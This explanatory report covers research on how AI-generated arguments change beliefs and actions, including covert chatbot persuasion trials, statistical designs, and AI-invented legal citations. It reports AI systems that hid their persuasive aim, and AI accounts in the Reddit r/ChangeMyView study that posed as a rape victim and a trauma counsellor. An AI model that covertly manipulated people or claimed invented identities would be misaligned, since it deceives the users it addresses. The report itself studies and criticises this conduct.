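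Defence lawyers exposed the errors in the CorMedix opinion. Their letter, published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), listed three cases for which the opinion gave the opposite of the actual outcome, and many quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. According to the ABA Journal, the opinion also said that CorMedix's chief executive had claimed to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", though nobody had alleged that the executive said so. Neals withdrew the opinion, and Wingate replaced the Mississippi order three days after issuing it.

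According to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*, investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited the CorMedix opinion before it was withdrawn, then dropped the citation when the defence pointed out the errors. Their lawyers had no reason to suspect ChatGPT because they were citing a federal judge, just as the Mill Road neighbour would name the resident as the source.

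The origin of the errors is much better established here than in Georgia, but only because a senator asked the judges and they answered. The errors alone couldn't have shown which tool the staff used. Wingate described the mistakes as failures to check information, not as errors in the core legal reasoning or the judgment. If he is right, the AI didn't change the result. But this is the judge's own account, and people are bad at identifying what influenced them.

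### Careless use and careful use

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it had 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill.

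The count has tripled in under ten months, but it does not measure AI use in court. Charlotin notes that the database covers court decisions, not every fake citation, and that it includes a few cases where somebody alleged AI use without confirmation. A filing enters the database only if it contains invented material that the lawyer missed, somebody notices, and a judge writes about it. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings and miss an invented case in 500. If opponents or judges notice half of these and judges write about 100, the database would record 1% of the AI-assisted filings. The count could then double because judges had become more watchful, with no change in how lawyers work.

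UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialised legal research tools produced false material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. But a lawyer who checks every citation will catch most of it, and the filing will then contain nothing to trace. The real cases the AI found will stay in, and they are probably more likely to sway a judge than an invented case that the other side can expose.

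Zhao and colleagues found a hint of this hidden influence in science. In papers with invented references, the real references were more skewed towards prominent authors than those in similar papers. They suggest that AI had recommended many of these real references too. The pattern is visible only across thousands of papers, so it can't establish whether AI recommended a particular reference.

The same would be true on Mill Road. If the chatbot had supported its point about the vans with an invented planning appeal, and the officer had copied that appeal from the resident's letter into a report for councillors, anyone could trace it from the letter to the report. If the resident had looked up the appeal, found nothing and deleted it, the letter would be better, but it would no longer contain the one detail that could have linked the argument about the vans to the chatbot.

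## How can belief change be measured in ordinary life?

Even if a council could trace every argument in the letters it receives back to a chatbot, it wouldn't know whether any of those arguments had changed someone's mind. Survey experiments can measure such changes, but their participants have agreed to read or discuss arguments they might never otherwise have encountered. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this "enforced exposure". A field experiment randomises what people encounter in ordinary use and measures the effects, so its result also depends on how often they encounter the argument.

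Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

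| | Shift in attitude (SD) | Shift on a two-option policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the covert chatbot moved people by less than 1 point and the overt conversation moved them by 9. The 9-point shift is close to the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their survey experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation.

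### How often the topic came up

The covert chatbot's effect was about 9% of the overt conversation's. The policy might have come up for only 9% of users, each of whom moved as far as they would have in an overt conversation, or it might have come up for everyone and hardly moved anyone. In the first case, a covert chatbot could be quite persuasive on subjects people discuss every day, such as their health, while in the second it would be nearly harmless on any subject. Comparing the groups' average attitudes can't distinguish these cases, but counting how often the policy came up in each person's conversations would help.

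Secrecy is unlikely to have weakened the chatbot. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argues people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. That was about 1.8 points less than with the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overt conversations probably have more effect than covert ones because the AI spends the whole conversation on one subject, not because people know it is trying to persuade them.

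In the same study, a version that wrote about 590 words per conversation worked at least as well as one that wrote about 1,230. But even 590 words on one subject is far more than a chatbot could add to an answer about mortgages without the user noticing.

Timing may explain some of the gap. If participants gave their opinions straight after the overt conversation, its effect had no time to fade, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In earlier chat experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the overt conversation's effect of 0.36 SD would fall to about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert chatbot's effect.

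### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Other evidence supports Kalla's point that people rarely volunteer to be persuaded. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. David Rand, who worked on the voter experiments by Lin and colleagues, told AIhub that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot in the first place. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

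*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects outside experiments and finds almost none. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that only 1.7% of voters replied to texts from its AI chatbot. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five that had used its models, none of which had reached a sizable real audience. Tadepalli also points out that Republican groups bought about 90% of the AI-generated ads, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

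The reply rate is good evidence of exposure, but the polls are weak evidence of persuasion. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Democrats might have won by more without the ads. A poll taken after people had seen the ads would also include any effect the ads had. Tadepalli compares the result with a forecast, but the question is what would have happened in the same election without AI.

Low exposure also matters less if persuasion is cheap, because a campaign could then accept many unanswered texts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and accounts for the cost of both. According to Simon, it estimated a cost of $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

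Kalla's conclusion holds best for a campaign or company that wants to change the minds of people who haven't asked. The survey experiments measured how far people's views move once they are in the conversation, so applying that number to a whole electorate would greatly exaggerate the effect. But the Mill Road resident went looking for arguments that supported a view they already held, while Kalla's covert chatbot argued against its users' views and waited for them to raise the topic. The experiment also measured belief change in the chatbot's own users, whereas the resident's letter was meant for other people.

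Even an average shift of 1 percentage point can matter. In a contest between two options, moving 1% of voters from one side to the other changes the margin by 2 points, enough to have changed the result of some close elections. But one company or campaign would have to push everyone in the same direction, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. The true effect may also be zero, because an experiment with 3,160 people can't measure such a small shift very precisely.

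### The sample a small effect needs

Researchers usually plan an experiment so that it has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The number of people needed in each of two groups is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD requires an $n$ of 15.68 ÷ 0.001156, or about 13,600 people per group, compared with 121 for an effect of 0.36 SD.

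Asking people for their opinion before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed. Most of the variation between people was there already, and researchers can subtract the part that the first answer predicts. If the first and last answers have a correlation of $r$, the required sample size is multiplied by $1-r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36 and the experiment needs about 4,900 people per group. Opinions drift over eight weeks, so the correlation might be lower. At 0.6, the experiment would need about 8,700 per group.

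If Kalla's three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people. With a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error would be about ±0.05 SD, so the covert chatbot's true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.085 SD. The estimate of 0.034 SD is therefore imprecise, but the whole range is far below 0.36, so the finding that covert persuasion did much less than an overt conversation is secure.

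An experiment of that size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD. An estimate has to exceed about 0.05 SD before researchers can rule out zero, so any experiment that detected the effect would overestimate it. If ten teams ran the same experiment and published only their clear results, readers would see two or three studies that all exaggerated the effect by half or more.

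Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. If 40% of the covert chatbot's effect remained after a month, detecting it would take about 85,000 people per group, or 31,000 with a good baseline measure. To measure effects this small, researchers need either help from a company with millions of users or a design that uses participants more efficiently.

### Offering a chatbot and using one

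Researchers can't make people use a chatbot as they normally would for eight weeks, but they can encourage a randomly chosen group to use one, for example by offering a free subscription. This randomised encouragement design lets researchers estimate the effect of the offer and the effect of use separately.

Suppose 60% of residents with a free subscription ask a chatbot about the bus lane, compared with 35% of residents without one. A month later, average support is 1 point lower in the first group. That 1 point is the effect of the offer, and it includes everyone who ignored it. If the offer changed opinions only by getting more people to ask, the whole difference comes from the extra 25%:

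$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{extra share who used it}} = \frac{1}{0.25} = 4 \text{ points}$$

The 4 points apply only to residents who asked because of the offer. Those who would have asked anyway may be more interested in local politics and harder to persuade. Comparing users directly with non-users would be worse, because people who ask a chatbot about a bus lane probably differed from their neighbours before they asked.

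Kalla's 0.034 SD is similar to the effect of offering a treatment rather than of receiving it. Everyone in the covert group had a chatbot set up to argue, but it argued only with people who raised the policy. If a third of the group raised it, the average effect on those people would be about 0.1 SD.

When few people reply to a chatbot, even a large effect on those who do can be impractical to detect. Suppose a political campaign randomly chooses which voters get a text from its chatbot, 1.7% reply, and the conversation moves each person who replies by 10 points. The average effect across everyone texted is 0.17 points, or 0.007 SD. Detecting it would take about 340,000 voters per group.

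A placebo solves much of this problem. The campaign could text a second group about something unrelated, such as recycling, and compare only the people who reply in each group. If replying depends on the person and not on the topic, the two sets of repliers differ only by chance. Detecting an effect of 10 points (0.4 standard deviations) among repliers takes about 100 repliers per group. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign could get them by texting fewer than 6,000 voters in each group.

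### Surveys that hide their purpose

Surveys rely on people to report what they think, and respondents may guess why they are being asked. Researchers reduce this risk by recruiting people to a panel, a series of surveys that covers many subjects and appears unrelated to the attempt to persuade them. For example, a question about bus lanes could appear between questions about bins and library opening hours.

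In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited voters to a series of surveys, then sent canvassers to some homes to talk about transgender people and to others to talk about recycling, as a placebo. The surveys continued for three months and did not mention the visits. Researchers could do the same with a chatbot by putting it in an app that people use for other things and sending the surveys under another name.

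*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* used part of this design in a survey experiment on immigration with 5,198 participants. Both a chatbot and human persuasion had more effect than a placebo, immediately and five weeks later, with no clear difference between them at either point. But participants answered the first questions in the same survey that exposed them to the persuasion, which made the purpose easier to guess.

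Hiding a survey's purpose among 40 unrelated questions leaves less room for questions about the belief being studied. A single question is a noisy measure, and noise lowers the correlation between people's first and last answers. Several questions about transport would reduce the noise, but they would also make the purpose easier to guess.

### Donated conversations

None of these designs shows what the chatbot actually told people. For that, researchers need conversation logs, and some ask participants to donate theirs.

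*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns users about risks in AI answers, combining 45 people's own chatbot conversations with surveys in each of two weeks. Participants' average rating of how correct chatbots are fell from 4.07 to 3.87. Both averages include all 45 people, so the comparison can't separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed between the weeks. The risks the tool detected were concentrated in a small share of the conversations, which the surveys alone couldn't have shown. If persuasion is distributed in the same way, an average over all users will hide most of it.

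A larger project collected answers to fixed questions instead of everyday conversations. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 people asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the US midterms. They asked twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's slant on a scale from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans).

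This design can show whether ChatGPT answers a Democrat and a Republican differently, which a researcher using a fresh account would miss. It doesn't measure what people came to believe after reading the answers. The researchers had asked about voting intentions beforehand, so a second survey afterward could have shown whether those intentions changed. Without a comparison group, though, they couldn't have separated ChatGPT's influence from that of everything else people heard in the last days of the campaign.

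People who donate their logs may use chatbots differently from people who refuse, and may delete conversations that embarrass them. Logs also show what appeared on the screen, but the person may not have read it. They are probably most useful alongside random assignment. A log from each of Kalla's participants, for example, could show how often the policy came up and how much the chatbot wrote about it.

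### Outages, bans and staggered launches

Researchers can treat it as a natural experiment when one group of people loses access to a chatbot and another keeps it, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. In spring 2023, for example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it.

Suppose a country blocks a chatbot that tends to argue against bus lanes. Over the following month, support for bus lanes falls by 1 point there and by 3 points in a neighbouring country where the chatbot is still available. If support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, the chatbot lowered it by 2 points in the neighbouring country. That assumption could be wrong, for example if the neighbouring country had a transport scandal that month. Researchers can check whether opinion in the two countries moved together in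 earlier months, but that doesn't guarantee that it would have kept doing so.

Change.org staggered the launch of its writing tool, which reached Australia later than the United States. Corpus and colleagues measured the petitions and the responses to them because the site recorded both, but nobody had been surveying its readers' beliefs. A researcher who learns of an outage after it starts can't go back and ask people what they thought the day before, so that information can come only from regular surveys that were already running.

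People also get around a ban by hiding their location or switching to another chatbot, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Most outages last hours, which is far too short to change national opinion about buses, but they could still be useful for studying text. If the share of council letters that mention delivery vans dropped on a day when a popular chatbot was down, the chatbot was probably supplying some of the arguments about vans.

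### When the control group hears the argument

Random assignment determines who reads an argument first, but readers may then repeat it to non-readers. In the invented figures for Mill Road, the letter lowers its readers' support by 5 points, from 57.5 to 52.5. Suppose 40% of non-readers hear about the vans from a reader, and hearing has half the effect of reading. Non-readers' support then falls by an average of 1 point, to 56.5. An investigator who compares the two groups finds a difference of 4 points instead of 5, and so underestimates the letter's effect by a fifth.

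Two-stage randomisation deals with this by including towns where nobody has read the letter. Researchers randomly choose which towns will get the letter, then randomly choose which residents of those towns will read it.

| | Average support |
|---|---|
| Towns without the letter | 57.5 |
| Towns with the letter, non-readers | 56.5 |
| Towns with the letter, readers | 52.5 |

The spillover is the 1-point difference between the first two rows, and the full effect on readers is the 5-point difference between the first and last rows. Researchers can also vary the share of residents who get the letter, say 10% in some towns and 50% in others, to see whether the spillover grows as more people read the letter.

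The study needs many towns, far enough apart that residents of one don't talk to residents of another. People in the same town share a newspaper and a council, so 100 answers from one town contain less information than 100 answers from 100 towns. If 2% of the variation in opinion is between towns, surveying 100 people in each roughly triples the sample needed. Detecting a spillover of 1 point (0.04 SD) would take about 9,800 people per group if their answers were independent. With 100 people from each town, it would take about 29,000 per group, or about 290 towns with the letter and 290 without.

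Kalla's experiment would avoid most spillover if the participants were strangers to one another. The estimate for the chatbot's own users would then be sound, but it would leave out anyone they talked to. A covert argument that shifted users' views by 0.034 SD would be unimportant if they never repeated it, but would matter more if each of them repeated it to several friends. The comparison between groups would look the same in both cases.

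### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, which has almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a symbol called a delta. The opinion, the replies and any apparent change of mind are all public and dated, which makes the forum attractive to persuasion researchers.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes comments on 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned to one of three versions of the AI. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose one, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478.

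| Comments by | Share that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, politics and so on | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The random assignment supports a comparison between the three versions. Personal details made no clear difference, as in the survey experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive.

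The comparison with humans is much weaker, because the researchers didn't randomise it. Members choose which posts to answer, while the researchers' software screened out posts that needed recent knowledge. Deletions also removed more than half of the AI's posts. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rate for the simplest AI would fall from 17% to about 8%, although deletions may also affect the human rate.

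The researchers also did not leave a random set of posts without an AI comment. Somebody who gave the AI a delta might have given one to a human who made the same point an hour later. The researchers could have measured how much influence the AI added by comparing the share of posters who changed their view with and without an AI in the discussion. A delta is also a public courtesy on a forum that expects open-mindedness, and nobody asked the posters what they thought a month later.

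The moderators later released the AI's comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. The researchers used a language model to code each comment for its tactics and checked samples by hand. About 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, 75% cited outside sources, and 65% appealed to personal experience. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or background. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found that most contained no claim to authority.

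Those claims of experience were invented, since a language model has never held a job. They also make the experiment a poor test of arguments, because a poster who awards a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may be trusting the counsellor's experience. The 17% therefore combines the effects of the AI's reasons and its false testimony. Jaidka and Ahmed can't separate these effects either, because the released comments don't show which version of the AI wrote each one, and the analysis covers what the comments contained, not which of them earned deltas. Their human baseline comes from other discussions, so some of the differences between AI and human comments may reflect the topics.

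### Consent and realism

Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract says the experiment was halted after a backlash, but their own timeline shows that it had already ended. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the last comments, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The backlash did, however, end the project before publication. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, took legal steps against the researchers. The researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish, the university told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

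Members had not agreed to take part, and the forum banned AI-generated comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Separate software had guessed posters' ethnicity and politics from their histories. In an announcement copied in the AI Incident Database, the moderators also complained that the researchers had changed the study without a formal ethics review of the change.

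The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Disclosure would have made the study less realistic, because members who knew that a comment came from an AI experiment would have been reacting to the experiment too. Paid participants also know they are being watched. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

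That defence applies to keeping the AI secret, but not to inventing a rape victim. An AI could have argued about teachers' pay without claiming to be anyone, and the study would have been just as realistic and easier to interpret. The researchers could also have asked the moderators first. The moderators might well have refused, but that is a poor reason for not asking. One of them told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and listed earlier studies that the forum had joined.

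In a report copied in the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson said the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging, and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The committee now plans stricter reviews and intends to consult online communities before such studies.

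Kalla's design is a possible compromise between realism and consent. People can agree to join a study and use a chatbot that researchers provide, without knowing which opinion will be measured. The researchers explain the full purpose at the end. This is less realistic than ordinary use, because participants know they are being studied and may use the chatbot differently, but only volunteers are exposed to the covert arguments.

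This compromise is hard to apply to spillover. If a volunteer repeats a covert argument to a neighbour, the neighbour becomes part of the experiment without consenting, and the researchers would have to survey the neighbour to measure the effect. An experiment that starts with true arguments about an ordinary matter, such as a bus lane, would expose the neighbour to little more than a normal conversation does. Neither the invented trauma counsellor nor a chatbot that makes up court cases could meet that standard.

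## Do changed beliefs turn into changed decisions?

Nearly all the experiments so far measured opinions, so they leave open whether AI-generated arguments change what people do. Even if a flawless field experiment showed that the point about delivery vans had turned the Mill Road neighbour against the bus lane, the council would notice only if the neighbour wrote a letter, signed a petition or spoke at a meeting. Most people who dislike a bus lane do none of these things.

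Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both beliefs and decisions. In two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults about real petitions by organisations such as the Woodland Trust and Refugee Action. About four in five participants chatted for roughly seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign and to hide that aim. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

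A participant counted as having signed only if they opened the petition page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates, and pressed the button. They could stop at any point. The table shows how much more often, or how much more, the persuaded group acted than the control group.

| Action | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
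| Directing charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donating from their own bonus | +£0.08 | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click (maximum 100) | +2.3 | not measured |

The clicking result is weak because it could be due to chance when the researchers exclude a petition on child poverty. The other 2025 results were fairly consistent across the eight causes.

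These actions require little effort. Signing takes a minute and brings some unwanted emails, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution against assuming the same for decisions such as whether to get vaccinated. Still, the experiments show that AI persuasion changes more than the numbers people pick on an opinion scale.

### Why the correlation matters

Most persuasion research compares methods, such as AI with humans or facts with stories. An opinion survey is a good substitute for measuring action if the methods that change opinions most also produce the most action. Suppose opponents of the Mill Road bus lane test two letters and get these invented results.

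| | Fall in support for the bus lane | Extra emails to the council per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A, full of traffic figures | 8 points | 2 |
| Letter B, with the council's address and a deadline | 3 points | 6 |

A researcher who had only the opinion survey would recommend Letter A, and the council would get a third as many emails. If results like these are common, the existing ranking of persuaders and techniques may not predict well what people do.

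Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether larger effects on beliefs came with larger effects on decisions. In 2025, they ran 15 versions of the persuasive conversation (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and calculated each version's effect on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would mean that one effect perfectly predicted the other and 0 that it didn't help predict it. In 2026, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18.

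Neither figure is precise. With 15 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies, from −0.6 to 0.8. Each version in 2025 also had only about 430 participants, so its measured effect on signing could easily be off by 2 points by chance, and such errors pull a correlation towards zero. The results rule out a close match between opinion and action, but a moderate relationship could still exist.

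Comparing instructions directly gives more convincing evidence. In the 2025 experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount with that instruction (12 points) as without it (13 points). In the 2026 experiment, the same instruction was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the rest. In both experiments, participants' reports of how much they had learned closely tracked the effects on support (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not the effects on signing.

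This matters for the earlier finding that AI beats elite debaters. The best explanation for that lead was the number of factual claims, so the lead might be smaller for actions than for beliefs. In the charity test, an AI raised more than professional canvassers, which suggests that some of the lead carries over. But Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the AI in that test was instructed to show what a donation would achieve, which is a different approach from presenting many facts about an issue.

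### What got people to sign

The strategies' effects on signing the petition varied much less than their effects on support for it. The most effective strategy, which let the AI combine all the techniques, raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Effects on support ranged from almost zero (0.02 SD) to 0.25 SD.

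When very different techniques produce similar results, something they have in common may be the cause. Everyone in the persuaded group spent several minutes thinking about a petition while an AI encouraged them to sign it, and nobody in the control group did. An additional group whose AI described the petition neutrally and then asked for a signature would show how much the arguments added. Without such a group, the 19.7 points reflect the effect of the whole conversation and shouldn't all be credited to the AI's arguments.

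Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. The researchers tested whether supporters' opinions stayed put because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the difference. They relate the difference to a distinction in political science between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

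The Mill Road resident is an example of mobilisation. They disliked the bus lane before opening the chatbot, and a survey before and after would probably show no change. But if writing the letter without the chatbot would have taken a whole evening, they might never have written it. The chatbot's help would then count as influence, because the definition used here covers what a person does as well as what they believe. The eight-week trial by Kalla would have missed this kind of influence, because its covert chatbot argued against each user's existing view and the trial measured attitudes.

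Mobilisation also makes it less important that a change of opinion lasts. Most of an AI's effect on opinions fades within months, but a signature stays on a petition after the signer loses interest, and a councillor's vote still counts if the councillor regrets it the next morning. So the time between the argument and the decision may matter as much as how long the opinion lasts.

### Advice on household spending

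In the petition experiments, people's opinions about the cause could explain some of the signing. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), an economic experiment, separates belief from decision more clearly. In standard economic models, people who expect prices to rise have a reason to buy sooner, but in practice their spending responds only weakly to what they expect. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspect this is because many households don't know how to act on their expectations. A person can expect higher inflation without knowing whether to buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move their savings.

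In July 2026, researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly divided them into four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third received both, and a control group received neither.

The four groups let the researchers estimate the pass-through from belief to spending, with and without AI advice:

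$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{change in spending caused by the inflation figures}}{\text{change in expected inflation caused by the inflation figures}}$$

These invented figures show how the calculation works.

| Group | Expected inflation | Planned monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% | $2,000 |
| Inflation figures | 5% | $2,040 |
| AI conversation | 3% | $1,960 |
| Both | 5% | $1,960 |

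Without the AI, a 2-point rise in expected inflation adds $40 to spending (a pass-through of $20 per point), but with the AI it adds nothing. The second and fourth groups hold the same belief about inflation, yet their planned spending differs by $80 a month.

In the experiment, people mostly asked the AI about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The conversations had little effect on people's uncertainty, their explanations of inflation or their understanding of economic concepts, so testing participants on these would have revealed little of the AI's influence on their spending.

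People who cut back presumably changed their beliefs about what they should do as well as their decisions. Researchers who study influence usually ask what people believe about the world (how high will inflation be, will the vans divert?) and can miss a change in what people think the answer implies for them.

Besides giving advice, the conversation made people think about their budgets for several minutes. Some might have cut back after doing that with pen and paper. A comparison group that reviewed their budgets on paper would help separate the effect of the AI's recommendation from the effect of paying attention.

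Beliefs can also change without affecting decisions. *Essays on Economics of Beliefs* (Galashin, 2023) describes an experiment without AI in which 2,872 credit card customers of a large bank saw expert forecasts of inflation and the exchange rate. The forecasts strongly affected customers' expectations, but their card transactions and self-reported purchase plans showed no change.

The same could happen at the council. A councillor may have believed for months that vans will divert past the school but still intend to vote for the bus lane. If a chatbot suggests postponing the scheme until somebody has counted the vans, the councillor may vote to delay it without changing their belief about the traffic.

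### The 2026 midterms

If AI can change actions as well as opinions, large political campaigns are an obvious place to look for evidence. In the US midterms that Tadepalli examined, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, the polls were off by four points in the other direction, underestimating Democrats.

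A rough calculation shows how large an effect that result can exclude. Simon cites a figure of $100 per voter persuaded for traditional campaigning. At that rate, $187 million would persuade 1.87 million people, and Republicans would be about 1.5 million ahead after subtracting the Democrats' share. If all the money went to close races with 30 million voters between them, and everyone persuaded switched sides, a net 5 per cent of voters would have switched, changing the margin by 10 points. An effect that large would be hard to reconcile with what happened.

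If the ads were a tenth as cost-effective, the margin would change by one point. Nobody could detect a change that small in an election where the polls were off by four points for unknown reasons. The midterms are therefore evidence against an overwhelming effect from AI-made ads, but they are consistent with a modest effect or none.

We can't tell from election totals how much the ads affected votes, because voters also respond to many other things. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns conceded the ads weren't very effective, but they were guessing too unless they had shown the ads to a random part of the electorate.

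Even if researchers could isolate the ads' effects, they would learn little about the effects of AI's arguments, because "AI-generated" describes how somebody made the video. The script might make the same attack a human writer would have made, and whoever paid for the airtime could have bought it for an ordinary ad. Viewers also can't argue with an ad the way people could argue with the AI in the chat experiments.

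CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes political campaigns using chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of text conversations a day. Tadepalli reports that in the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

At that rate, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. If the chatbot affected everyone who replied as much as the 2026 petition experiment affected its participants, it would gain about 335 signatures. An effect of that size would help a petition drive but would rarely decide an election for Congress. The reply rate limits the effect the conversations could have had, although some voters who never replied may have read the opening message.

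The limit applies to one campaign. Low persuasion wasn't always a failure, because some campaigns used the chatbots mainly to record what voters cared about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that the aim was to make people feel "seen and listened to".

### Attention as the bottleneck

Tadepalli, like Simon, attributes the gap between experiments and elections to attention. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found the largest effects on signing, accept much of this explanation. They suggest that the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour may be getting people to engage, since every strategy they tried worked on people who engaged.

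Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, puts the argument in terms of two quantities:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{people reached} \times \text{average effect on each}$$

Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. A post that shifts a million readers by 1 point has ten times the total effect of one that shifts 10,000 readers by 10 points. A campaign that replaces its human writers with a better AI improves its persuasiveness, where there is less to gain than in reach.

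*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and the online information ecosystem, reaches a similar view from what political scientists know about audiences. It predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news however much of it AI produces, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. A prediction can't rule anything out by itself, but this one is consistent with the reply rate and the tiny effect in Kalla's trial.

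The paper also identifies ways AI could matter more. It could let groups produce material they previously lacked the staff to make, and the same would apply to a lone resident with a grievance about a bus lane. A government could also control how developers build AI, and so put its preferred account of events into a chatbot's ordinary answers. It wouldn't need to win anyone's attention, because people would come to the chatbot with their own questions.

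### Everyday advice

The argument about attention is strongest for messages nobody requested. It supports the opposite conclusion for chatbots that people already consult. Chatbots have so many users that, by Tappin's own reasoning, a small average effect from everyday answers could add up to more than a campaign's large effect on the few people who reply.

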